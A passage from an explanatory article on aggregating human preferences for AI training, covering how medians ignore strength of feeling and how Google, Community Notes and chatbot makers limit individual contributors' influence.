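A median also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If two raters value jokes in medical answers at 0.1 and a third values them at −5, the median is 0.1 and the model tells jokes, although the average is −1.6. The proof assumes the median approaches the average as more raters join, which is reasonable for roughly symmetrical preferences but not for lopsided ones like these. A minority with a strong, well-founded objection could therefore lose its influence along with the people who exaggerate.

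### Use by large companies

Some large companies limit each contributor's influence through the way they combine data. Google clips each user's update and adds noise when it trains its keyboard models. Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, lets users vote on which explanatory notes should appear under posts. Hoang and colleagues compare its approach to Tournesol's preference for videos with broad support, but they cite press reports that coordinated groups have infiltrated Community Notes.

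Much less is publicly known about chatbots. OpenAI's and Anthropic's data policies don't show whether either company takes medians, trains separate models on parts of the data or limits each account's influence in some other way.
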